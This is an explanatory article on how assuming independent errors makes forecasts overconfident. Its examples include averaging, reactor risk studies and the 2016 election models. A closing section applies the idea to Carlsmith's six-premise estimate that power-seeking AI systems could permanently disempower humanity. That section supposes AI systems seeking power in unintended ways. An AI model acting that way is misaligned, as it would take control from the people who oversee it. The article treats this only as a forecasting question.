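# Hidden independence assumptions that make AI risk forecasts overconfident

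## What does it mean for a forecast to assume independent errors?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, or a range for a quantity, such as a vote share or a date. Forecasters usually build one from several parts. They average polls, pool expert judgments, multiply the probabilities of the steps in an argument, or run a model with many uncertain inputs. Researchers use the same methods to forecast artificial intelligence (AI). They survey specialists about when machines will match people at most tasks, split the case for an AI catastrophe into a chain of premises, and model how fast the technology will improve. Anyone who combines parts in this way assumes something, knowingly or not, about how errors in one part relate to errors in another.

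When forecasters combine estimates, they usually assume that the errors in those estimates are unrelated. This assumption is convenient and sometimes true. When it is false, the combined forecast tends to be overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, or its ranges too narrow, for the evidence behind it. Some models of the 2016 US presidential election were overconfident in this way when they made Hillary Clinton a near-certain winner. An overconfident forecaster can be too sure that a danger is remote or too sure that it is close.

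### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

An error is the gap between an estimate and the truth. If a poll puts a candidate at 52% and the candidate gets 49%, the poll was three points too high. Nobody knows a forecast's error in advance, so statisticians describe its likely size using the variance or the standard deviation. If an estimate is not systematically too high or too low, its variance is the average squared error. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is roughly the size of a typical error.

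Two errors are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. Suppose two surveyors measure the same field, each with an accurate tape and a slightly unsteady hand. If one reads a little long, the other is no more likely to do so, and their errors tend to cancel when the readings are averaged. But if both tapes come from a batch that has stretched in the heat, both readings will be short by about the same amount. Averaging won't correct that, even with a hundred more surveyors using the same tapes. This is shared error, an error that pushes many parts of a forecast in the same direction. Pollsters call it systematic error.

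Most real cases lie somewhere between the good tapes and the stretched ones. Correlation measures how strongly errors are related, on a scale from -1 to 1. Errors that rise and fall perfectly together have a correlation of 1, errors that move in exactly opposite directions have -1, and independent errors have 0.

Two quantities can have a correlation of 0 and still depend heavily on each other, so measuring a correlation near zero does not show independence. For example, if a number is equally likely to be -1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its square is exactly 0, even though the number completely determines the square. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) considered the sum of two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. They calculated how widely the probabilities for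 the sum could vary if an analyst knew nothing about how the two numbers were related, then repeated the calculation with the correlation known to be 0. Almost all of the uncertainty remained, and knowing the correlation did not help at all for the extreme sums, which are the ones risk analysts usually care about.

For events, the matching idea is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. A flight might have a 20% chance of leaving late on an average day, but a 60% chance if the plane arrived late from its previous trip. Two events are independent when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other.

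Errors can also come from a model's inputs or from the model itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to address this because reactor safety studies combine many small probabilities into one. Its 2017 guidance separates parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, from doubt about the model itself, which arises where analysts could represent some part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct. Doubt about whether a model has the right form at all is commonly called structural uncertainty. For example, a pump's failure rate is a parameter, while whether the plant needs one pump or two to survive a given accident is a question of structure.

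Structural error is almost by definition shared, since all of a model's results depend on the same structure. Analysts also handle it less well than parameter uncertainty. According to the NRC, methods for parameter uncertainty are fairly mature, but analysts who doubt a modelling choice typically just pick one approach. They could include several rival models and weight them by credibility, but few do.

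### What averaging can remove

Take n estimates of the same quantity. Each has an error with variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The derivation is short. The average is the sum of the estimates divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n². The variance of the sum has n pieces of size s², one for each estimate, and n(n − 1) pieces of size r·s², one for each estimate paired with each other estimate. Add them, divide by n², and the formula follows. When r is 0 it shrinks to s²/n, the textbook rule by which a hundred independent estimates cut the typical error to a tenth. When r is above 0, it helps to write the same formula another way:

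r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n

As the number of estimates n grows, only the term divided by n shrinks. The variance of the average never falls below r·s², which is the shared error.

Some numbers make the size of the effect plain. Suppose each of 100 estimates has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1 point. If their correlation is 0.2, which sounds mild, it is 4.6 points. Suppose also that the average comes out 3 points above some threshold that matters, and that the errors follow the usual bell curve. Someone who assumes independence will put the chance that the truth lies above the threshold at 99.9%. Someone who allows for the correlation will put it at about 74%. Both have the same data and the same best guess. (A sum behaves like an average in this respect, which matters for AI timeline models that add up the lengths of successive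 stages.)

Statisticians often restate the formula as an effective number: how many independent sources would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. It is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

so 100 sources with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 4.8 independent ones. As n grows the effective number creeps up towards 1/r and stops there.

| Correlation between errors | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth | 1,000 sources are worth | Ceiling |
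|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which called the upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources "remarkably low". Winkler had already published a way to combine such sources in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981). Morrison and Schmittlein's *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) gave a geometrical explanation of the result and described what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

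*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same 1/r ceiling for experts who give probabilities rather than estimates of quantities. In its model too, a crowd of perfectly correlated experts is no more accurate than one of them. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), which models experts who see some of each other's forecasts before they report, still starts from the 1985 description of errors.

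Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected measurements of the correlation between experts' judgments. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to estimate how many pages the magazine would sell, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the *Time* staff's errors were as correlated as their answers, the thirteen were equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. But r is the correlation between errors, and two people's answers can also be correlated because both track the truth. The figures therefore show only that r could be large.

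Broomell and Budescu also modelled why judges agree. In their model, each judge takes a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past sales, and adds some random noise. Judges agree more when the cues agree with one another, when there are more cues, and when the judges weight them alike. They agree less when there is more noise. Agreement among the cues had the largest effect, so experts with quite different ideas about what is important can still reach the same wrong answer if all the available evidence points to it. Broomell and Budescu also report Hogarth's earlier finding that adding a judge who lowers the average correlation among a group's judges helps the group more than adding one chosen purely for individual accuracy.

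### When everything must happen, or anything may

Arguments about risk often consist of steps that must all hold for the conclusion to hold. Suppose there are six steps, each with a probability of 70%. If they are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

Now suppose the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the favourable kind, each step has a 90% chance of holding, and in the unfavourable kind, each has a 50% chance. Within either kind, the steps are independent. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the probability that all six hold is 53% in the favourable world and 1.6% in the unfavourable one, which averages to 27%. That is more than double the 12% from multiplying six independent 70% chances.

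The two worlds stand for any doubt that affects all the steps together. For example, the theory behind the argument may be right or wrong as a whole, or the forecaster may be habitually optimistic or pessimistic. The doubt can be modest. In this example, the correlation between any two steps is only about 0.19.

The rule that handles such cases properly is the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

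The rule holds whether or not A and B are independent. For a longer list, each step takes its probability given that all the earlier ones have held. In the two-world example those probabilities are 70%, 76%, 81%, 84%, 87% and 88%, and their product is the correct 27%. They rise because each step that holds is evidence that we are in the favourable world. The probability of being in that world starts at 50%, then rises to 64% after one step has held and 95% after five. The sixth step is therefore nearly as likely as it would be if we knew we were in the favourable world.

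When any one of several events would be enough, wrongly assuming independence can have the opposite effect and make the outcome look too likely. Suppose there are six routes to some outcome and each has a 30% chance of opening. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one opens is 100% minus the 12% chance that all six stay shut, which is 88%. Now suppose the routes share a doubt, as the steps did, so that each has a 10% chance of opening in one world and a 50% chance in another, equally likely world. The chance that all six stay shut rises to 27%, and the chance that at least one opens falls to 73%.

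Leaving out the same kind of shared error can understate or overstate a danger, depending on how the forecaster frames it. The estimate will be too low if the forecaster lists steps that must all happen before a disaster (an all-of estimate), and too high if the forecaster lists routes, any one of which leads to it (an any-of estimate).

Ferson and colleagues set out the limits that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 for the probability of combined events, which hold for any pattern of dependence. If six steps each have a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold can be anything from 0 to 70%. If six routes each have a 30% chance of opening, the chance that at least one opens can be anything from 30% to 100%. These ranges are too wide to be much use by themselves, but a little knowledge about the dependence narrows them. If each step is at least as likely to hold once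 the earlier ones have held, the chain rule puts the chance that all six hold between 12% and 70%. Assuming independence gives the 12%, the lowest value in that range, so it is hardly a neutral starting point.

One step's success can also make the next less likely, in which case 12% is too high. Ferson and colleagues illustrate this negative dependence with two backup safety systems, one of which always starts first in response to a particular kind of trigger and so takes most of the wear. An analyst who doesn't know whether the steps make each other more or less likely has no good reason to assume independence as a compromise.

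### Where the assumption gets in

The chain rule doesn't require independence, so a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of an argument's steps has not necessarily assumed it. That depends on which probabilities they multiply. Someone asked for the probability of step four will naturally give its probability on its own, which is 70% in the example. The chain rule uses the probability of step four given that the first three steps hold, which is 84%. Multiplying the standalone probabilities assumes independence, even if the person who gave them believes the steps are connected. Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate, because the forecaster has to imagine that several doubtful things have turned out true and then ask what else would be different.

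A forecaster who is unsure of the 70% estimate may give each step a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with random inputs to get a spread of results. The simulation can still assume independent errors if it draws each step's value separately, because a high draw for one step will often meet a low draw for another and the errors will tend to cancel. For example, if a separate coin toss sets each of the six steps' probabilities at either 90% or 50%, the probability that all six hold is 12%, the same as if each were known to be 70%. If a single toss sets the probability for all six steps, the result is 27%.

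Reactor engineers know this problem as the state-of-knowledge correlation. When analysts estimate the probabilities of two or more events from the same data, NRC guidance requires them to correlate the uncertainties, because an error in the data affects every one of those events. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, shows what is at stake with a pair of identical pumps, where trouble comes only if both fail. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the engineers' name for such studies.) Call the failure probability X, and let it be uncertain. Squaring the average of X gives about 2 chances in 100 million that both pumps fail. But both pumps have the same X, so the right quantity is the average of X squared, and

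average of X² = (average of X)² + variance of X

Including the variance raises the answer for two pumps to about 6 in 100 million, three times the figure without it. For three pumps, the variance raises the answer by a factor of 15. For a pair of emergency diesel generators, it raises the answer by only about half, because their failure rate is less uncertain relative to its size. The same equation applies to the six-step example. For its first two steps, the square of the average is 49% and the variance adds 4 points, so the true figure is 53%.

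For any given failure rate, Deng's pumps fail independently. All of the extra risk comes from not knowing the rate, so an engineer who looked only for physical links between the pumps, such as a shared power supply, would miss it. Similarly, the steps of an argument may have no causal connection and still rest on one person's judgment.

Software makes it easy to assume independence without saying so. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, noted that most simulation packages of the time treated inputs as independent by default, and that several had no way to enter a correlation. In one of his test problems, the goal is to estimate how often the product of two uncertain quantities exceeds 14. The standard simulation gives 6.5%, but without information about how the two quantities are related, the answer could be anywhere between 0 and 25%. Ferson found that analysts routinely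 assume independence among all their variables and often do not say so.

Ferson and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence about dependence does not justify treating independence as the default, as some would, and that analysts should carry their ignorance through to the answer. Their argument is logically strong, but a forecaster who follows it strictly may end up with a range of 0 to 70%, which is too wide to guide a decision. In practice, forecasters usually have to judge which errors are likely to be shared, and roughly how strongly.

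People rarely examine the assumption that errors are independent, in large part because of how forecasts are usually laid out. Each premise has a stated probability, each expert has an entry in the survey, and each input has a range, so readers can dispute any of them. The independence assumption is usually left unstated. Forecasters make it when they multiply unconditional probabilities, divide a variance by n, or leave a software setting at its default. If they had to write "learning that the first step held would not change my estimate of the second", many of them would see that they did not believe it.

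## Why did some 2016 election models make Clinton a near-certain winner?

Every major forecaster who worked from polls in 2016 favoured Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate for US president, over Donald Trump, the Republican who went on to win. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, a review by Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues for the pollsters' professional association, put their estimates of her chance of winning at 71% to over 99%. The New York Times gave her 85% on the day before the vote, and HuffPost's *It’s Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016) gave her 98.2%.

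FiveThirtyEight, the site of the statistician Nate Silver, was at the bottom of that range, and the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, was at the top. According to Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016), a post on the clothing company's data blog, they named the same winner in all fifty states and got the same five wrong: Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They disagreed mainly about how far off the polls as a whole might be.

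### From polls to a probability

Americans choose a president state by state. Nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to whoever wins there, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the vote in every state, judge how wrong each estimate may be, and work out how those errors could affect the electoral vote total.

Kremp (2016) published a model of this kind with its code. By 3 November it used 1,268 polls. Kremp treated each poll result as the sum of the national mood, the state's own leaning, the polling firm's usual lean, random noise, and an error shared by every poll of that state. The model then simulated a plausible result for each state and totaled the electoral votes. It repeated this many thousands of times, and Clinton's chance of winning was the share of simulations in which she reached 270.

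Much of the random noise in a poll is sampling error, which arises because a poll reaches only some voters and a different sample would give a slightly different result. For a poll of 800 people, the typical sampling error is about 1.8 points on a candidate's share of the vote. Averaging 25 such polls reduces it to below 0.4 points. But if the 25 polls also share an error with a typical size of 1.5 points, perhaps because all the pollsters expect too few rural voters to turn out, the average is typically off by 1.54 points. Pooling 100 polls only brings that down to 1.51. A forecaster who counts sampling error alone will think the 25-poll average is more than four times as precise as it is.

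Assuming independent errors also makes a forecast overconfident when the forecaster combines the states. Suppose Clinton leads by 4 points in each of three states, and the typical error in such a lead is 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, Trump has a 21% chance in each state. His chance of winning all three is 1% if the errors are independent, but about 10% if their correlation is 0.75.

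Kremp's online election-night tool, *update prob*, shows how strongly states can be linked. Clinton's chance of winning the election started at 90%, but fell to 25% if she won New Hampshire and Trump won Pennsylvania. Forecasters expected her to win 323 electoral votes, so she could have lost Pennsylvania's 20 and still won with 303. Her chance fell so far because a loss in Pennsylvania would have meant that the polls were probably wrong in other close states too.

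### How much error polls share

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical poll missed a candidate's share of the two-party vote by 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins of error imply.

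They then fitted a statistical model to separate the error shared by all polls of a race from the differences between those polls. The shared error averaged about 2 points, sometimes towards one party and sometimes towards the other. A 2-point error in a candidate's share is a 4-point error in the lead, because whatever one candidate gains the other loses. Forecasters quote errors in both units, which causes some confusion.

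| Office | Typical error of one poll | Error expected from sampling alone | Average shared error | Share of polls whose 95% margin contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 74% |
| President | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 88% |

Presidential polls were more accurate than the others, which partly excuses the 2016 forecasters. Still, an error of 1.2 points in a candidate's share means an error of 2.4 points in the lead, and many states were closer than that in 2016. Part of this error is specific to each state, so the error shared across the whole country would usually be smaller.

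Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several reasons why polls err in the same direction. Telephone surveys all miss people without telephones. Pollsters use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, so unexpected turnout affects all their polls. Supporters of the candidate who is behind are also less willing to answer, and most firms don't correct for this.

Kremp allowed for shared error by giving polling errors in different states a high correlation of 0.7, but he assumed a standard deviation of only about 1 point on a candidate's share. If errors follow a bell curve, the historical average error of 1.2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5. A forecaster can get the correlation roughly right and still be overconfident by underestimating the size of the correlated errors.

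### The Princeton forecast

Wang began combining polls in 2004 and kept the method simple. His program took the median of recent polls in each state, in Washington, D.C., and in the five congressional districts that award their own electoral vote, and turned each median into a probability of winning. It then combined those probabilities into a distribution of electoral votes, treating the contests as independent. Wang used this distribution to calculate what he called the Meta-Margin, the amount all the polls would have to move in the same direction to make the election a toss-up.

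The last step was to guess how far the election result might fall from the Meta-Margin. The whole forecast depended on this shared error. Wang modeled its likely size with a t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but gives large misses a higher probability.

Two days before the vote, Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, explained his site's 98–99% probability of a Clinton win. The Meta-Margin, the site's measure of her lead, was 2.6 points, and he had set the typical error at between 0.5 and 0.8 points. An error of 0.5 gives Clinton a 99.3% chance of winning, and 0.8 gives her 97.6%. He chose these small values because the polls' shared lean had averaged only 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections.

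Six elections are a small sample because each gives only one observation of the error that all its polls shared, even if there were thousands of polls in those years. Wang also wrote that day-to-day changes in the Meta-Margin would show the effect of correlated error, since unrelated errors cancel and leave only common movement. But this catches only errors that change. If every poll leans 3 points towards Clinton from June to November, that error causes no movement in the Meta-Margin. A reader commenting on the post asked what would happen if many pollsters' turnout models were off in a similar way and Trump beat his polls in the industrial Midwest.

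Wang added an update saying that a larger error of 1.1 points was more reasonable and would make Clinton's chance 95%, but he declined to change the site's calculation so late. Wang's *Final Projections 2016* (2016), posted on the morning of the election, gave a Meta-Margin of 2.2 points and a 93% chance "using the revised assumption" of 1.1 points. Most people saw the site's unchanged figure, which The Daily Princetonian's *U. professor eats bug on live television* (2016) reported as 99%.

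Wang explained the 93% in a letter to a reporter, which he published on the Princeton Election Consortium site before the 2020 election. He wrote that it came from a Meta-Margin of 1.1 points and a shared error he had set below 1 point. He added that an error of 2 points would have given Clinton a 68% chance. A bell curve roughly reproduces both figures. With a lead of 1.1 points, a standard deviation of about 0.75 points gives 93%, and one of 2 points gives about 71%. Wang's own curve gives 69% with an error of 2 points.

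But the lead in his final post was 2.2 points, and 1.1 was the error. The letter most likely counts in vote share, where a 2.2-point lead is 1.1 points above a tie. This would also explain why he put the polls' shared error in 2016 at about 2 points in the letter, when he had put it at 4 just after the election. If so, the 68% corresponds to a 4-point error in the lead. The table shows the win probability his own curve gives for his final lead of 2.2 points.

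| Assumed typical error in the lead | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 0.8 points | 96% |
| 1.1 points | 93% |
| 2 points | 82% |
| 4 points | 69% |

On election night, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that he had misjudged the correlated error "by a factor of five", and that this was why he had given Clinton a 99% chance of winning when other forecasts gave her a lower one.

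Wang had made a similar choice in August. He had been using 6 points, the typical movement in campaigns since 1952, to judge how far opinion might move by November. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Sharpening the 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016), he halved it to 3, because campaigns since 1996 had been steadier and 2016 looked like one of them. This change alone raised Clinton's chance from 78% to 92% by one of his two methods and from 86% to 95% by the other. It also made a Clinton landslide less likely, since assuming too little shared movement narrows a forecast on both sides. Wang thought the best objection was that 20.5% of voters were undecided or backing a third party, against 9.5% in 2012.

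Critics often blame the Princeton forecast's failure on the assumption that states are independent. Wang (2016) disagreed in replies to readers under his post *Politics & Polls #20*. He accepted that the daily snapshot assumes independence and misses errors particular to one region. But he said he had allowed for a swing common to all states, because the Meta-Margin moves as a whole. He blamed the polls' 4-point error and the fact that he had allowed too little for it.

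Wang is right about how his model worked, but allowing for only a very small common swing is in effect assuming that the states are nearly independent. Suppose each state's lead has its own error with a typical size of 3 points, on top of an error common to all states. If the common error is typically 0.8 points, the correlation between two states' errors is 0.07. If it is 4 points, the correlation is 0.64.

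### Early votes and last year's errors

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked with Kremp on updating the forecast, admitted a plainer mistake in *Election forecasting updating error*. Many Americans vote before election day, and analysts try to estimate from those ballots how a state will go. Gelman and Kremp added such estimates to a model that already had correlated errors between states, but treated the errors in the early-vote estimates as uncorrelated. Their forecast probability of a Clinton win went close to 100%.

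Anyone who projects a final result from early ballots has to assume something about the people who haven't voted yet, and will probably make a similar assumption in every state. Suppose there are ten such estimates, each with a typical error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a typical error of 1.6 points. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of 3.7 points. Gelman wrote that the agreement between the polls and the early votes had given "a false feeling of near-certainty". News stories had described early voting as good for Clinton in Florida and North Carolina, but Trump won both.

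Drew Linzer, who built the forecast for the political site Daily Kos, had considered correlated errors but judged them small. In his last pre-election post on his blog, Votamatic, he gave Clinton an 88% chance of winning and argued that errors in different states were less correlated than people might expect. He cited the 15 closest states in 2012, where Barack Obama beat his polls in eight and Mitt Romney beat his in seven.

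An even split means that the shared error was small in 2012, but it is very little evidence of how large the error could be in another year. In 2016, by Linzer's count, Trump beat the polling averages by 5 points on average across all the states. The averages had Clinton ahead by 2 points in Florida and North Carolina, 5 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 7 in Michigan. To check whether a few bad pollsters were responsible, Linzer removed the two firms that had supplied 29% of his polls and ran the model again, but the result barely changed.

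### What FiveThirtyEight did differently

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about a 30% chance of winning, while other forecasters gave him between 0.1% and 14%. In *Not all forecasters got it wrong*, Irizarry (2016) traced the difference to an extra term in FiveThirtyEight's model for a bias that affects every state at once. Nobody can measure this bias from one election's polls, but past elections show how much it varies, and Irizarry put the variation in FiveThirtyEight's model at about 2%. When a simulation includes this term, upsets in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan tend to happen together.

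Silver's FiveThirtyEight forecast that Clinton would win the national popular vote by 3.6 points and gave her an 81.4% chance of winning it, according to Rafalab's *Statistical models*, a chapter of Irizarry's textbook. If the error follows a bell curve, those two figures imply that Silver allowed for a typical error of about 4 points in her lead. This is five times the 0.8 at the upper end of Wang's setting, the same factor that Wang named on election night.

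Shared error may not be the whole explanation. Irizarry noticed that FiveThirtyEight's adjustments to the polls moved them about 1.5 points towards Trump on average. If Clinton's popular-vote lead had been 1.5 points larger, the same spread would have given her about a 90% chance instead of 81%. Linzer, by contrast, thinks FiveThirtyEight trusted the polls less but did not read the data as more favourable to Trump. If Irizarry is right, some of Silver's success came from a better central estimate.

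In *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2020), Volkening, Linder and colleagues used equations from epidemiology to model the intention to vote Democratic or Republican as an infection that spreads within and between states. They fitted the model to the 2016 polls and simulated the election 10,000 times with random noise added. Trump won about 5% of the time when the noise in each state was independent, and about 21% when it was correlated between states with similar shares of Black voters, Hispanic voters or adults without a college education.

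The noise was equally strong in both versions, so only the correlation can explain the fourfold increase. The finding is more convincing because an earlier version, in which an indexing mistake had matched states with the wrong populations, gave similar results. Which states are linked seems to matter much less than whether any are linked.

Before the election, a forecaster doesn't know which way the polls are wrong, so shared polling error makes the forecast wider without moving its centre. A calculation in Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) is easy to misread on this point because it shows the effect of error in one direction. It uses a hypothetical state where Clinton leads by 3.5 points, one model gives her a 70% chance and another gives her 99%, and it shows how these chances fall if the polls overstate her lead by up to 4 points. The last row of the table shows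 how error of unknown direction affects the 99% model, assuming a bell curve.

| Shared error in the lead | 0 | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% model, polls known to favour Clinton | 70% | 65% | 59% | 53% | 47% |
| 99% model, polls known to favour Clinton | 99% | 95% | 84% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% model, direction unknown (typical size) | 99% | 97% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

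So a forecaster who had properly allowed for a 4-point error would have given Clinton a 79% chance in this state, not 37%. Uncertainty about the direction of the error cannot push her chance below 50% while she leads in the polls.

### Why the polls missed together

Kennedy and colleagues found that the national polls of 2016 were among the most accurate since 1936. They showed Clinton about 3 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2. State polls failed, especially in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which Trump won by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

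The best-supported explanations for the polling errors were ones that would affect many polls at once. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania made up their minds in the last week, and in Wisconsin those voters favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. That shifted the final margin there by about 4 points compared with an even split, and no earlier poll could have caught it. Many state pollsters also failed to adjust for education, even though graduates leaned towards Clinton and answer surveys more readily than other people. Most tests found no evidence for the popular theory that Trump voters were too shy to admit their choice.

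A forecaster couldn't have fixed this in advance by shifting every poll towards the Republican. State and national polls had underestimated the Democrat in 2000 and 2012, and Kennedy and colleagues call the direction of the miss in any given election "tantamount to a coin flip". (The polls underestimated Trump again in 2020 (Scientific American, 2020).) But forecasters could have known the usual size of the miss.

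### Was it only bad luck?

A single election can't show that the forecasts giving Clinton an 85% to 90% chance were wrong, because events with a one in ten chance do happen. Irizarry makes a related point about FiveThirtyEight, that if the candidates it gave a 70% chance won every time, 70% would be the wrong number.

The case against the 99% figure doesn't depend on who won. The polls that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues analysed all date from 2014 or earlier, so the evidence of shared error already existed. Three days before the vote, Silver wrote that a model with Clinton at 98% or 99% was "not defensible", as Washington Monthly (2016) reported. Wang himself came to prefer a larger error before any votes were counted. With the Meta-Margin at 2.6 points, increasing the assumed error from 0.5 to 1.1 points raises Trump's chance from 0.7% to 5%. Since the result depended so heavily on one guess,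 the forecast shouldn't have put Clinton above 99%.

Linzer and Wang both defended themselves by saying, correctly, that no reasonable forecaster could have used those polls to make Trump the favourite. But they could have done what Silver did and favoured Clinton without being nearly certain she would win.

Before the election, Wang had also argued that the exact figure hardly mattered. He wanted to help readers decide where to put their time and money, and he considered the presidential race settled at either 91% or 99%. One reader replied that if the favourite truly has a 91% chance in each of four elections, the chance that at least one favourite loses is about one in three. With a 99% favourite each time, that chance falls to 4%.

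## Does multiplying the steps of an argument understate the risk from AI?

Several researchers have estimated the risk from AI by splitting the argument for it into steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities. The best-known estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got about a 5% chance that people will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. Such a product can be far too low if the same doubt affects every step. In the earlier example, six steps at 70% each had a joint chance of 27%, but multiplying them gave 12%. Whether Carlsmith's estimate is too low for this reason depends on what his six numbers mean and how well anyone can estimate them.

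### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system would beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, like research, strategy or persuasion. It would also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

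| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
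| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small increases in the premises' probabilities would have been enough. If each of the first five rises by 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, the product doubles to 10%. If each falls by the same proportion, the product drops to 2.3%.

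Carlsmith got about 1% using low figures for all the premises and about 40% using high figures for all of them. He also drew a figure for each premise at random from a range, which narrowed the spread, but he noted that this "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations". A person who is too pessimistic about one premise may well be too pessimistic about the rest, and separate draws don't account for that.

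Carlsmith did not assume independence. Each of his probabilities is conditional on all the earlier premises, so multiplying them follows the chain rule. For example, he put the fourth premise at 65% because the chance of a large failure "goes up a lot" once people have strong incentives to build these systems and the safe ones are much harder to make, both of which come from earlier premises.

An appendix suggests the size of one such connection. Carlsmith leaves out the premise about incentives there and lowers the probability of the third premise from 40% to 35%, because he expects unsafe systems to be less tempting when incentives are weak. Combined with his 80% for strong incentives, these figures imply that the third premise would be only 15% likely if incentives were weak. Someone who multiplied 80% by the standalone 35% would get 28% for the two premises together, instead of the correct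 32%. That understatement is small, but similar ones at every step would add up.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so an objection to Carlsmith's 5% has to be either that some of those probabilities are wrong or that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. He accepts the second point, calls 5% a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two to account for it.

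### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, thinks the method of multiplying steps is itself misleading. He cites Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. Trump had passed four by the time Yudkowsky wrote in March 2016. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74%.

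Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look too unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. People multiply standalone probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know the difference update too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages toward the nomination changes their minds less than watching him do it. They also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage. And because they prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely, which tempts a motivated sceptic to list more.

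The right numbers can be extreme. The 74% corresponds to something like a 90% chance on one of the remaining stages and 80% on the other, and few people would have been willing to write those down in 2015. According to the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid such numbers, since they have learned to distrust a stated 90%.

Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was too low, and Yudkowsky grants that a low figure might not have been crazy. But uncertainty that affected every stage could have changed the estimate a lot. Suppose Silver had allowed a 10% chance that Trump's support was solid, and had given him a 90% chance of passing each stage if it was and 46% if it wasn't. The average chance for each stage would still be 50%. But the chance of passing all six would be 6%, nearly four times the unrounded 1.6% that Silver's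 method gives, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two would be 59%.

Yudkowsky's worst example was a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had split the prospects of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) into many steps. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was by far the likeliest. He accepted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method, but he wanted to see more examples of how it performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled in the discussion that its top forecasters split questions into steps all the time.

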